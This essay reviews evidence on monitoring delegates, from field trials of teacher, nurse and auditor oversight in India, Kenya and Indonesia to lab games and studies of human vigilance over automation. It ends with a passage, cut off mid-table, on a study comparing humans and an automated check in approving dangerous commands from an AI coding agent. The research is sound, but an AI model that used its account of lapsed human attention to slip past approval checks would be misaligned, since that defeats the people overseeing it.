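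### A penalty that the administration took away

Seva Mandir next tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same part of Rajasthan, but it only supplied the attendance information, and the government decided what happened to nurses who stayed away. The nurses staffed small rural health posts, which an earlier survey had found closed 56 percent of the time.

Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, describe two concurrent trials. Seva Mandir monitored attendance every Monday at 33 randomly chosen posts with a single nurse, with 39 similar posts for comparison. It also monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 posts with two nurses, with 12 posts for comparison. On monitored days the nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times with a machine that printed the date and time. The district's chief medical officer announced that a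 nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did it again in another month, she would face suspension.

From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found 59 percent of the monitored single nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30 percent of the unmonitored ones. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were at work less often than the unmonitored ones. The effect on the second nurses lasted longer but also disappeared by the end.

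The size of the early success is uncertain. Visits to the comparison posts began only in September 2006, and the plausible range for the Monday gap is about zero to 57 percentage points. The early gap across all days of the week was 24 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

As the nurses stopped coming, the official number of absences hardly changed. Instead, the records showed more "exempt days", on which other duties supposedly kept the nurse away, and more days with a broken machine. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she got a working one, which required meeting a monitor at her post. By staying away, she could delay both the repair and the monitoring for weeks.

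Nurses needed help from their supervisors at the local health centre to get exempt days. The supervisors were supposed to verify these days, and only they knew whether a nurse had really been on other duties. They would not share their lists with Banerjee and colleagues, who nevertheless confirmed that official meetings had not become more frequent. The increase was in fieldwork, such as surveys and immunisation, where nobody could tell whether the nurse had done any. Seva Mandir sent the chief medical officer graphs of the rising exemptions, but the number of exemptions kept increasing.

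Banerjee and colleagues think that the health officials had never wanted the scheme. They could hardly refuse it because the head of the district had asked for it, but they were the ones who had to listen to the nurses' complaints. Cancelling a rule that asked people to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing, so it was easier to keep the rule and excuse everyone from it.

In the scheme's last months, the stamping, registers and monthly reports continued, but few nurses lost pay, and attendance fell back to the level of the comparison posts. The penalties did not lapse at a randomly chosen time, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between posts. But attendance at the comparison posts rose slightly over the same months, so a general problem keeping nurses at home is unlikely to explain the fall.

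J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research centre that helped to run the trial, concludes that such incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. This goes too far. A rule with no exemptions would punish a nurse for being out vaccinating children, which is part of her job. The teachers' scheme also had an exemption, which let a teacher with a faulty camera phone a hotline and receive credit for the missing day. This did not undermine the scheme, since Seva Mandir ran the hotline itself and wanted the schools open.

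### Minibus owners who could see the data

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, put tracking devices in commuter minibuses in Nairobi, Kenya, and randomly chose which owners could see the data in a mobile app. The owners stood to lose money if they ignored it. The devices recorded each vehicle's location, its daily productivity and how safely the driver drove. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), reports 255 minibuses.

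Drivers have to pay the vehicle's owner, much like taxi drivers who rent their cabs, and they have little reason to take care of a vehicle that someone else has to repair. According to a summary by PEDL, a research programme on firms in low-income countries, owners with the app lowered the payment and expected drivers to work harder and take fewer risks in return. Their drivers worked longer hours and did less of the risky driving that leads to repair bills. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose.

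Monitoring here mainly led to a better deal for drivers who did what the owner wanted. An owner who cannot see how a driver treats the vehicle has to protect himself with a high fixed payment, but he can offer easier terms once he can see it. This required no outside body to punish anybody, but the person reading the data had to be able to change the contract the same week, which the nurses' monitors could not do.

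### Auditors and village meetings in Indonesia

A trial on the Indonesian island of Java included both kinds of overseer, the distant official and the person with a direct stake. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to use a government grant to surface a dirt road. The average project cost about $8,900, and government auditors normally inspected around 4 percent of such projects. Olken chose subdistricts by lot and arranged for 283 villages in them to be told, before building began, that auditors would definitely inspect the project and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

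Olken also ran a second experiment, for which he assigned villages at random. Officials had to account for the money at three public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided who got one. In some villages his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting. In others it attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and read a summary of the replies aloud.

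To find out how much money had disappeared, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and measured the sand, rock and gravel in them. Others asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the cost estimated from this information with the village's own accounts. Since some material is lost even without theft, such as sand blowing off a truck, he also built four short test roads to measure these normal losses. The table gives the share of reported spending that the engineers could not account for, first in villages without the measure and then in villages with it.

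| Measure | All main road costs | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% | 24.0% → 16.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% |
| Invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% | 36.9% → 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 20.9% → 18.0% | 36.9% → 26.7% |

Olken estimates the effect of the audits at about eight percentage points, though his figures range from roughly five to nine depending on the method and which costs he includes. The auditors made their final visits only after the engineers had finished measuring. Some villages had already been audited during construction, and they did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. The expectation of an audit evidently reduced the losses, as deterrence theory would suggest.

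Even so, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork failures, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without proper tenders. Such findings may embarrass an official but do not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Audits were a more serious threat to village heads when an election was near. Olken estimates that where one was due within two years, the certainty of an audit cut missing spending to about 6 percent.

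Auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who had been hired, so audits may also have moved some of the corruption into hiring. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages. That is a large difference, since only 30 percent of all households surveyed had any such work. Another possible explanation is that officials trusted their relatives to build a road that would pass inspection. Olken leans towards corruption as the explanation but calls his evidence suggestive.

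The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40 percent, and participants discussed corruption more often. But only 3 percent of meetings ended in a serious step such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, and the total amount missing barely changed.

The exception was wages, where the invitations roughly halved the losses. A common trick was to persuade villagers to work unpaid for the good of the community and then bill the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this at a meeting could claim the money for himself, whereas someone who exposed missing gravel would make an enemy of the village head for a benefit shared by everyone who used the road. Villagers' ignorance about materials does not seem to explain the difference, because their suspicions matched overpriced materials better than they matched missing wages.

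*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyses Olken's data and disputes his conclusion about the meetings. It finds that invitations and comment forms cut losses substantially in villages without an audit and had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may have seen no point in confronting their officials if government auditors were about to do it for them. The idea is plausible, but splitting a finished trial into smaller groups makes chance patterns easier to find, and a new trial would be the way to settle it.

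Guaranteed audits are also expensive. Olken thought a lower rate would be enough, and told Conner (2007), in *Crushing Corruption*, that a prominent letter warning of a 20 percent chance of an audit would make people more accountable. His experiment compared only audit rates of 4 and 100 percent, so it cannot show how much of the effect would remain at 20 percent.

### Pollution auditors who no longer answer to the polluter

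A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the people being inspected were themselves auditors, included a 20 percent rate. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required the more heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose a client. On paper, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But the going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

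Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement over two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Half of them, chosen by lot, came under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the organisers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
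- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old rules reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, when 59 percent actually did.

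Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Under the old system, the regulator had the power to punish but lacked reports it could act on. It hardly read the audits because it assumed they were false, and industry had even gone to court to abolish them on the ground that the regulator never followed them up.

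This is the best evidence in the group for making auditors independent of the people they audit, but it is evidence for a whole package: random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeated readings and pay for accuracy. These changes arrived together or in quick succession, and no plant got just one of them. A regulator that only stopped factories from choosing their auditors might gain much less. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but it does not come from a randomised comparison. The repeated readings at least made it possible to catch a false report, whoever paid the auditor. The people who take those readings could also lie, though they have no client to please.

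### High failure rates, short trials and easy measurements

Most of these workplaces had a lot of room for improvement. A good scheme can halve absence, which gains 21 percentage points where four teachers in ten are missing. In an office where 4 percent of staff are away without a reason, it gains only two points, and the cameras cost as much to run. Results from the school trial suggest the same pattern. Attendance rose by 24 points among teachers who had scored below the median on a skills test and by 15 points among those above it. Both groups ended up at 78 percent, so the lower-scoring group gained more because it had started lower.

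A trial's length can affect its apparent result. The nurses' scheme was a striking success after six months, and a trial that ended then would have supported extending it to other districts, but the effect later faded. The teachers' scheme held up far better. When visitors returned to the schools between September 2006 and September 2007, attendance was 72 percent with cameras and 61 percent without, a gap about half its original size. The Indonesian officials went through only one round of audits that were certain to happen. Over several rounds, they might have learned which kinds of theft the auditors missed, or the auditors might have learned to look for them.

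All the trials also depended on something that a machine or a visitor could measure, such as a face in a photograph, the depth of gravel or the dust from a chimney. In the schools, teachers with cameras did not neglect the rest of their job, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests can happen when only part of a job is measured. When at school, they were as likely as the other teachers to be in the classroom, to be talking to the children and to have used the blackboard. After a year their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil up about seven places in a hundred. Teachers said in interviews that they spent little time on preparation, so turning up was the main effort the job required.

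Getting the nurses to their posts achieved much less. Even in the months when the penalties worked, about as few patients came as before. Visitors who found a post open typically saw at most one patient there. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers had given up on the public clinics, that six months was too short to win them back, or that villagers did not want the kind of care on offer. Many distrusted the nurses, suspecting them of being interested only in sterilisation.

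## Laboratory and survey evidence that checking can backfire

The penalties for absent nurses in Rajasthan lost their effect when officials stopped enforcing them. Even when the rules are enforced, checking might fail if the people being checked take offence and do less. An assistant who used to stay late, unasked, to correct postcodes may stop after learning that the manager now counts the files every evening. The inspection game leaves out this reaction because the delegate in it has no goodwill towards the manager to begin with.

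The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that tighter monitoring disciplines workers but can also make them think their employer expects them to cheat, which can erode their loyalty. He expected this loss of loyalty to matter most between people who know each other. On that view, monitoring is less likely to backfire with staff who work at a distance.

### A game with an optional minimum

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published the best-known test in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired students anonymously and gave one student in each pair, the delegate, 120 points worth money. The other, the delegator, started with none. The delegate could give up any number of points, and the delegator received two for each. The transfer represents a worker's effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker.

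Before the transfer, the delegator chose whether to impose a minimum on the delegate. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. The delegate said how much they would give in each case before learning which one applied, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices with and without a minimum.

If the delegate transfers x points, he keeps 120 − x and the delegator gets 2x. A transfer of 40 leaves both with 80. A delegate who cares only about money gives nothing when no minimum is set and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a delegator who expects this should always impose the minimum. The results did not match this prediction.

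| Minimum available | Average transfer, delegate left free | Average transfer, minimum imposed | Delegator's average income, free | Delegator's average income, minimum imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

A minimum of 5 cut the average transfer by half. Most delegators seem to have expected this, since about three-quarters of them chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10. About half chose not to impose a minimum of 20. At that level the loss nearly disappeared, because people who would have given little or nothing had to give at least 20.

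To test whether delegates had simply treated the minimum as a hint about how much was enough, Falk and Kosfeld imposed a minimum of 10 on another group themselves, instead of letting the delegator choose. These delegates gave considerably more than those whose delegator had chosen the same minimum. Delegates apparently gave less because the delegator had decided to restrict them, and many said afterwards that they took this decision as a sign of distrust.

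The minimum in this game is enforced automatically, so nobody monitors anyone. In a 2008 experiment closer to real monitoring, David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval let delegators choose how intensively to check on delegates doing a task. Most delegates worked harder under more monitoring, as the economic theory predicts, but Dickinson and Villeval also found some evidence that effort fell once monitoring passed a certain level. The drop depended partly on a personal link between delegator and delegate, which fits Frey's argument.

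### How large the hidden costs are

A required minimum raises transfers from people who would have given less, but it may lower transfers from people who would have given more. This reduction is the hidden cost of control, and it can be smaller than the gain from the first group.

Suppose that three delegates in ten would give nothing if left free and the other seven would give 30 points each, an average of 21. Requiring a minimum of 10 gains the delegators 30 points from the three. If the seven take mild offence and give 27 each, control has a hidden cost of 21 points, but the delegators still come out 9 points ahead. If the seven are angrier and give only 20 each, the hidden cost is 70 points and control backfires, lowering the average to 17.

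Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the game four more times with 476 students in all, using the low and medium minimums, where Falk and Kosfeld had found the biggest losses. The hidden costs largely appeared again, but they were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control, so the results were closer to the milder of the two cases above. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". That is fair if the question is whether control hurts the delegator, but the two studies mostly agree that some people give less when controlled.

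Both teams also gave their students a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, asking how motivated they would be if an employer did or did not control them. The repetitions matched the original study on the questionnaire, but not on behaviour in the game. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues suspected that the money explained the difference, so they had another 228 people play the game for a flat fee that did not depend on anyone's choices. This time the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits.

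One likely reason is that people lose nothing by being generous when the points are worthless. Fewer people then give so little that a minimum would make them give more, and generous people have more to withdraw. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason for caution about opinion surveys, because an employee who tells a researcher that monitoring would make her work less is answering a hypothetical question, and hypothetical answers in this experiment exaggerated the damage.

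The reaction also depends on why and how the delegator imposes control. In later versions of the game, people minded a required minimum less when it protected money that already belonged to the delegator, or when it applied to everyone rather than to one person. A manager who searches every assistant's folder will probably cause less resentment than one who searches only the new assistant's.

### Projects in the Nigerian and Ghanaian civil services

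Students who meet for an hour in a laboratory have no careers or colleagues to consider. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) looked for a similar pattern in the Nigerian federal civil service, whose organisations are responsible for projects such as wells, roads and clinics. Independent engineers had assessed how far each project had progressed, so the completion figures do not depend on reports from the officials in charge. Rasul and Rogger coded about 4,700 of these assessments by hand.

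They combined the assessments with a survey of management in the organisations responsible. Interviewers asked officials how their organisation worked and turned the answers into two scores, using a method that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had developed for private firms. The autonomy score was higher where staff had a say in planning and carrying out policy and could adapt projects to local conditions. The second score, which covered both incentives and monitoring, was higher where the organisation collected performance indicators, reviewed them and rewarded staff for good results.

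Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the study, completion rates were 18 percent higher when autonomy was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of an organisation from the average), and 14 percent lower when incentives and monitoring were higher by the same measure.

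This correlation may arise because troubled offices attract monitoring, rather than because monitoring backfires as it did in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Suppose well-run offices finish 70 percent of their projects without much supervision, and badly run ones finish 40 percent. Ministers order weekly reviews in the badly run offices, and completion there rises to 50 percent. A survey taken afterwards would show closely monitored offices with a completion rate 20 percentage points lower than the rest, although monitoring had helped every office that received it.

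Rasul and Rogger dealt with part of this problem by comparing similar projects in different organisations and adjusting for characteristics of both. That comparison should have shown whether closely monitored offices had simply been given harder things to build. It cannot rule out that bad leadership, in ways no survey recorded, caused both the delays and the reviews. The 4,700 projects also do not provide 4,700 separate tests of a management style, because management scores belong to the 63 organisations.

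*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) found the same pattern in Ghana, using records of 3,628 projects and a survey of nearly 3,000 civil servants across every ministry and department of the central government. Autonomy was again associated with more completed work, while incentives and monitoring were associated with less. Finding the pattern in a second country makes a chance result less likely, but the same bias would appear if ministers in Ghana also send more reviewers to failing offices.

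The Ghanaian study measured completion using progress reports that the organisations wrote themselves. An organisation that nobody checks can more easily report a half-built clinic as finished, so monitoring could lower recorded completion by making reports more honest, even if it delayed no construction. The Nigerian engineers' assessments are less vulnerable to this problem. The results from the two countries agree, which suggests that false reports are not the whole explanation.

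Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, conclude that reforms built on stronger incentives and monitoring "may backfire in some organizations". The data can support little more than that, because the score combines monitoring with incentives and cannot show which did the harm, if either did. Rasul and Rogger attribute the Nigerian results more to the multitask problem than to hurt feelings. In their account, officials have many duties and incentives that reward the wrong ones.

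In a trial reported in 2021, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues worked with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, to shift some authority over purchases from the officials who approved spending to randomly chosen purchasing officers. Because the officers were chosen at random, the results don't depend on which offices attract monitoring. Prices fell by 9 percent with no loss of quality. The gain was larger where the approving official tended to hold up purchases until the end of the financial year. Less oversight therefore improved results largely because some of the overseers were slow. Where approving officials were prompt, purchasing officers responded better to performance pay.

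### Electronic monitoring at work

Employers can now count keystrokes, record calls and track vehicles at little cost, and psychologists call this electronic performance monitoring. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) pooled results from 94 independent samples with about 23,000 people in total. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it was associated with more stress, whatever form it took.

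Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), a separate team, got much the same answer. They combined 233 results from 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Monitoring correlated at 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly. The two teams searched the same literature at nearly the same time, so their estimates overlap and aren't independent confirmations.

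These effects are small. If half of a group of workers are monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59 percent of the unmonitored ones, where 50 percent would mean no difference. An employer might accept this much extra stress in exchange for better work, but on average the monitored workers did no better work.

An average effect near zero can hide large positive and negative effects that cancel out. *The Invisible Eye*, a paper in *Personnel Psychology*, reports two field studies of electronic monitoring. In one, employees who were assessed more often scored higher on call quality. The frequency of assessment was not randomly assigned, and more frequent assessments may also have brought more frequent advice, so coaching may explain part of the difference.

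Ravid and colleagues also examined which features of monitoring matter. Workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and intruded less, though openness did not remove the stress. In an early version of the work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), Ravid, White and colleagues also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. For the manager with the fifteen files, these findings favour telling the assistant that she will search the folder and why, and not using the webcam. The evidence is modest, but the advice is easy enough to follow anyway. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one study with another, and a firm that explains its monitoring may also treat its staff better in other ways.

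### Why workplace trials look more favourable

Cameras and daily pay halved teachers' absence in Rajasthan, and guaranteed audits reduced the money missing from Indonesian road projects. These results seem at first to conflict with the finding that monitoring has no average effect on performance.

Much of the conflict can be explained by what happened to people who failed a check. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the teachers' cameras would have achieved nothing without the daily bonus, which is roughly what the meta-analyses found for electronic monitoring. Many of the studies in those meta-analyses compared people who were watched with people who were not, with little at stake for either group. This explanation fits the results well, but testing it directly would require giving some workers monitoring alone, some monitoring with consequences and some neither.

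The effect of checking also depends on how much effort people make before it begins, and the evidence for this is better. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, delegates who were left free gave about 25 points. A minimum of 5 was far below what most already gave, so there was little to gain from imposing it. Raising the minimum to 20 removed nearly all of the net loss. In the Indian schools, absence was common, so there was much more shirking to prevent. A manager whose assistants already do more than she asks has less shirking to prevent and risks losing more goodwill if she checks on them.

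Some tasks also suit checking better than others. In a 2021 article on the Ghanaian data, Rasul, Rogger and Williams sorted the projects by how clearly the work could be defined in advance. The link between monitoring and poor completion was weaker for the clearly defined projects. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study still compares offices that chose their own management practices.

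The effect of the checks' purpose has been tested less in real workplaces. Laboratory games show that people object less to being controlled when they consider it justified, and the meta-analyses find a similar pattern in attitudes. None of the workplace trials compared workers who were told the checks were there to help them with workers who were told the checks were there to catch them, while keeping everything else the same.

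Study design also explains part of the clash. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues showed that hypothetical choices overstate hidden costs, which weakens surveys that ask people how they would react. Field trials can understate these costs, because a trial that measures only attendance will miss a loss of goodwill in everything else a person does. The teachers with cameras showed no sign of such a loss, however. If checks had been provoking the call-centre workers to cheat, the workers should have cheated less when monitoring fell, but many did not change their behaviour.

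These results do not rule out that checking could backfire among well-motivated professionals whose work is hard to measure, where the laboratory results and civil service surveys suggest it would.

### Costs that a machine does not impose

Most of the harm from checking in this evidence depends on how the delegate feels about it. The delegate has to recognise the check, take it as distrust or an intrusion, and care. A valve has no such reaction, so a manager protects no goodwill by checking it less and gains nothing by showing it trust. Falk and Kosfeld's delegators, by contrast, often earned more when they left people free.

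It is less clear whether checking can backfire with an AI agent than with a valve, because the agent learned from human writing and may reproduce some human responses to being told it is under suspicion. Results from students and civil servants cannot show whether an agent's work gets worse.

Checking has other drawbacks whether the delegate is a person or a machine. Slow approval delays a program just as the approving officials in Punjab delayed purchases. People also often work alongside the machine. If an assistant uses an AI agent to update the files, a log of everything the agent did also shows when the assistant started, what she asked for and how long she was away from her desk. The manager may lose much of the assistant's goodwill by checking that log, even if the agent is unaffected.

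## How well people supervise machines in experiments and in use

A manager can check a machine all day without causing resentment, but her attention may lapse after a while. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, and makers of AI agents now collect data on it from their users.

### The clock test

In 1943, British air force operators of airborne radar were missing German submarines on their screens. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. He recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory experiment, which he published in 1948.

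Each volunteer watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial, one step a second, and had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, these double jumps happened 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 99 percent of the movements required no response.

Over a two-hour watch, people missed more and more of the double steps. Accounts differ on whether performance fell most steeply within the first half-hour or just after it, but it stayed low from then on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, presents results from three early laboratories. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

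Mackworth also tested remedies. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Telling people to expect more signals when the pointer passed through a "danger zone" made no difference. Another group had to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply after it came and they were encouraged to try harder. The encouragement may have helped, but according to the review the interruption itself is the more likely explanation, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The review also describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Someone who has to watch a machine will probably benefit more from short, regular breaks than from a reminder that the job matters.

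Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement, they may want to be surer before reporting a signal, or they may stop looking. Experiments in the 1960s supported the first two explanations. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which greater caution and lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than a loss of sensitivity did.

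Caution matters because people become more cautious about reporting when there is rarely anything to report. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When such rows were rare, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. People who check a good machine are in a similar position, since they rarely see a fault.

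### When the machine is nearly always right

Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to do, but most people who supervise machines have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested that situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

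In one experiment, participants supervised an automated routine that was meant to catch malfunctions. For some participants, the share it caught stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with a changing one. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, although it is often cited as evidence that good automation makes people careless. People seem to have settled into a habit when the routine was predictable, and to have had more reason to keep checking when it changed.

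When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This seems to contradict the clock test, but these sessions lasted only half an hour, and a malfunction on the display may have been easier to see than a double step. The volunteers could notice failures when they looked, but when they also had to manage steering and fuel, they paid less attention to the job the routine was already doing. This is reasonable until the routine misses something important. An office worker who answers her own post while an AI agent updates the contract files is making the same choice.

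### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, that this problem arises from the way engineers divide work between people and machines. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the automatic system. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

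A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write readings in a log. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A signed log, like an acknowledgement, is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought about its contents.

Taking over from a machine is even harder than watching it. An experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. He also usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such preparation.

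An automatic controller may compensate for a fault so well that nobody sees a trend until the fault is too large to control. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in this, since the computer was given the job on the ground that human judgement was not good enough for it.

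Her remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems might need the most training, because their operators get so little practice in normal work. She advised against making a computer fail on purpose to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. (Planting known errors in finished work carries less of this risk if the checker knows about the practice.) The paper argues from earlier studies and industrial examples and contains no new experiment. The skills it discusses are those of process control, but its central point applies to any system reliable enough that people stop practising, yet still occasionally in need of their help.

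### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, experimental Uber software was driving a Volvo through Tempe, Arizona, when the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data and on video from a camera facing the operator.

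| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
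| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had built in the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the design relied on the operator to recognise the danger and act without any signal from the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

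The operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

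The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. But deliberately watching a programme is different from the drift of attention that Mackworth measured, and the inspection game offers another explanation. Uber's penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal, yet supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing its operators, so an operator who broke the rule ran little risk of losing her job. The two explanations are compatible, since an operator may use her phone both because the car nearly always drives well and because she is unlikely to be caught.

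Uber had also removed safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

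### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Supervising an AI agent often means answering permission prompts. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company announced that it would replace most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human review.

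A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment that Anthropic had set up, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

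The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89 percent).

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
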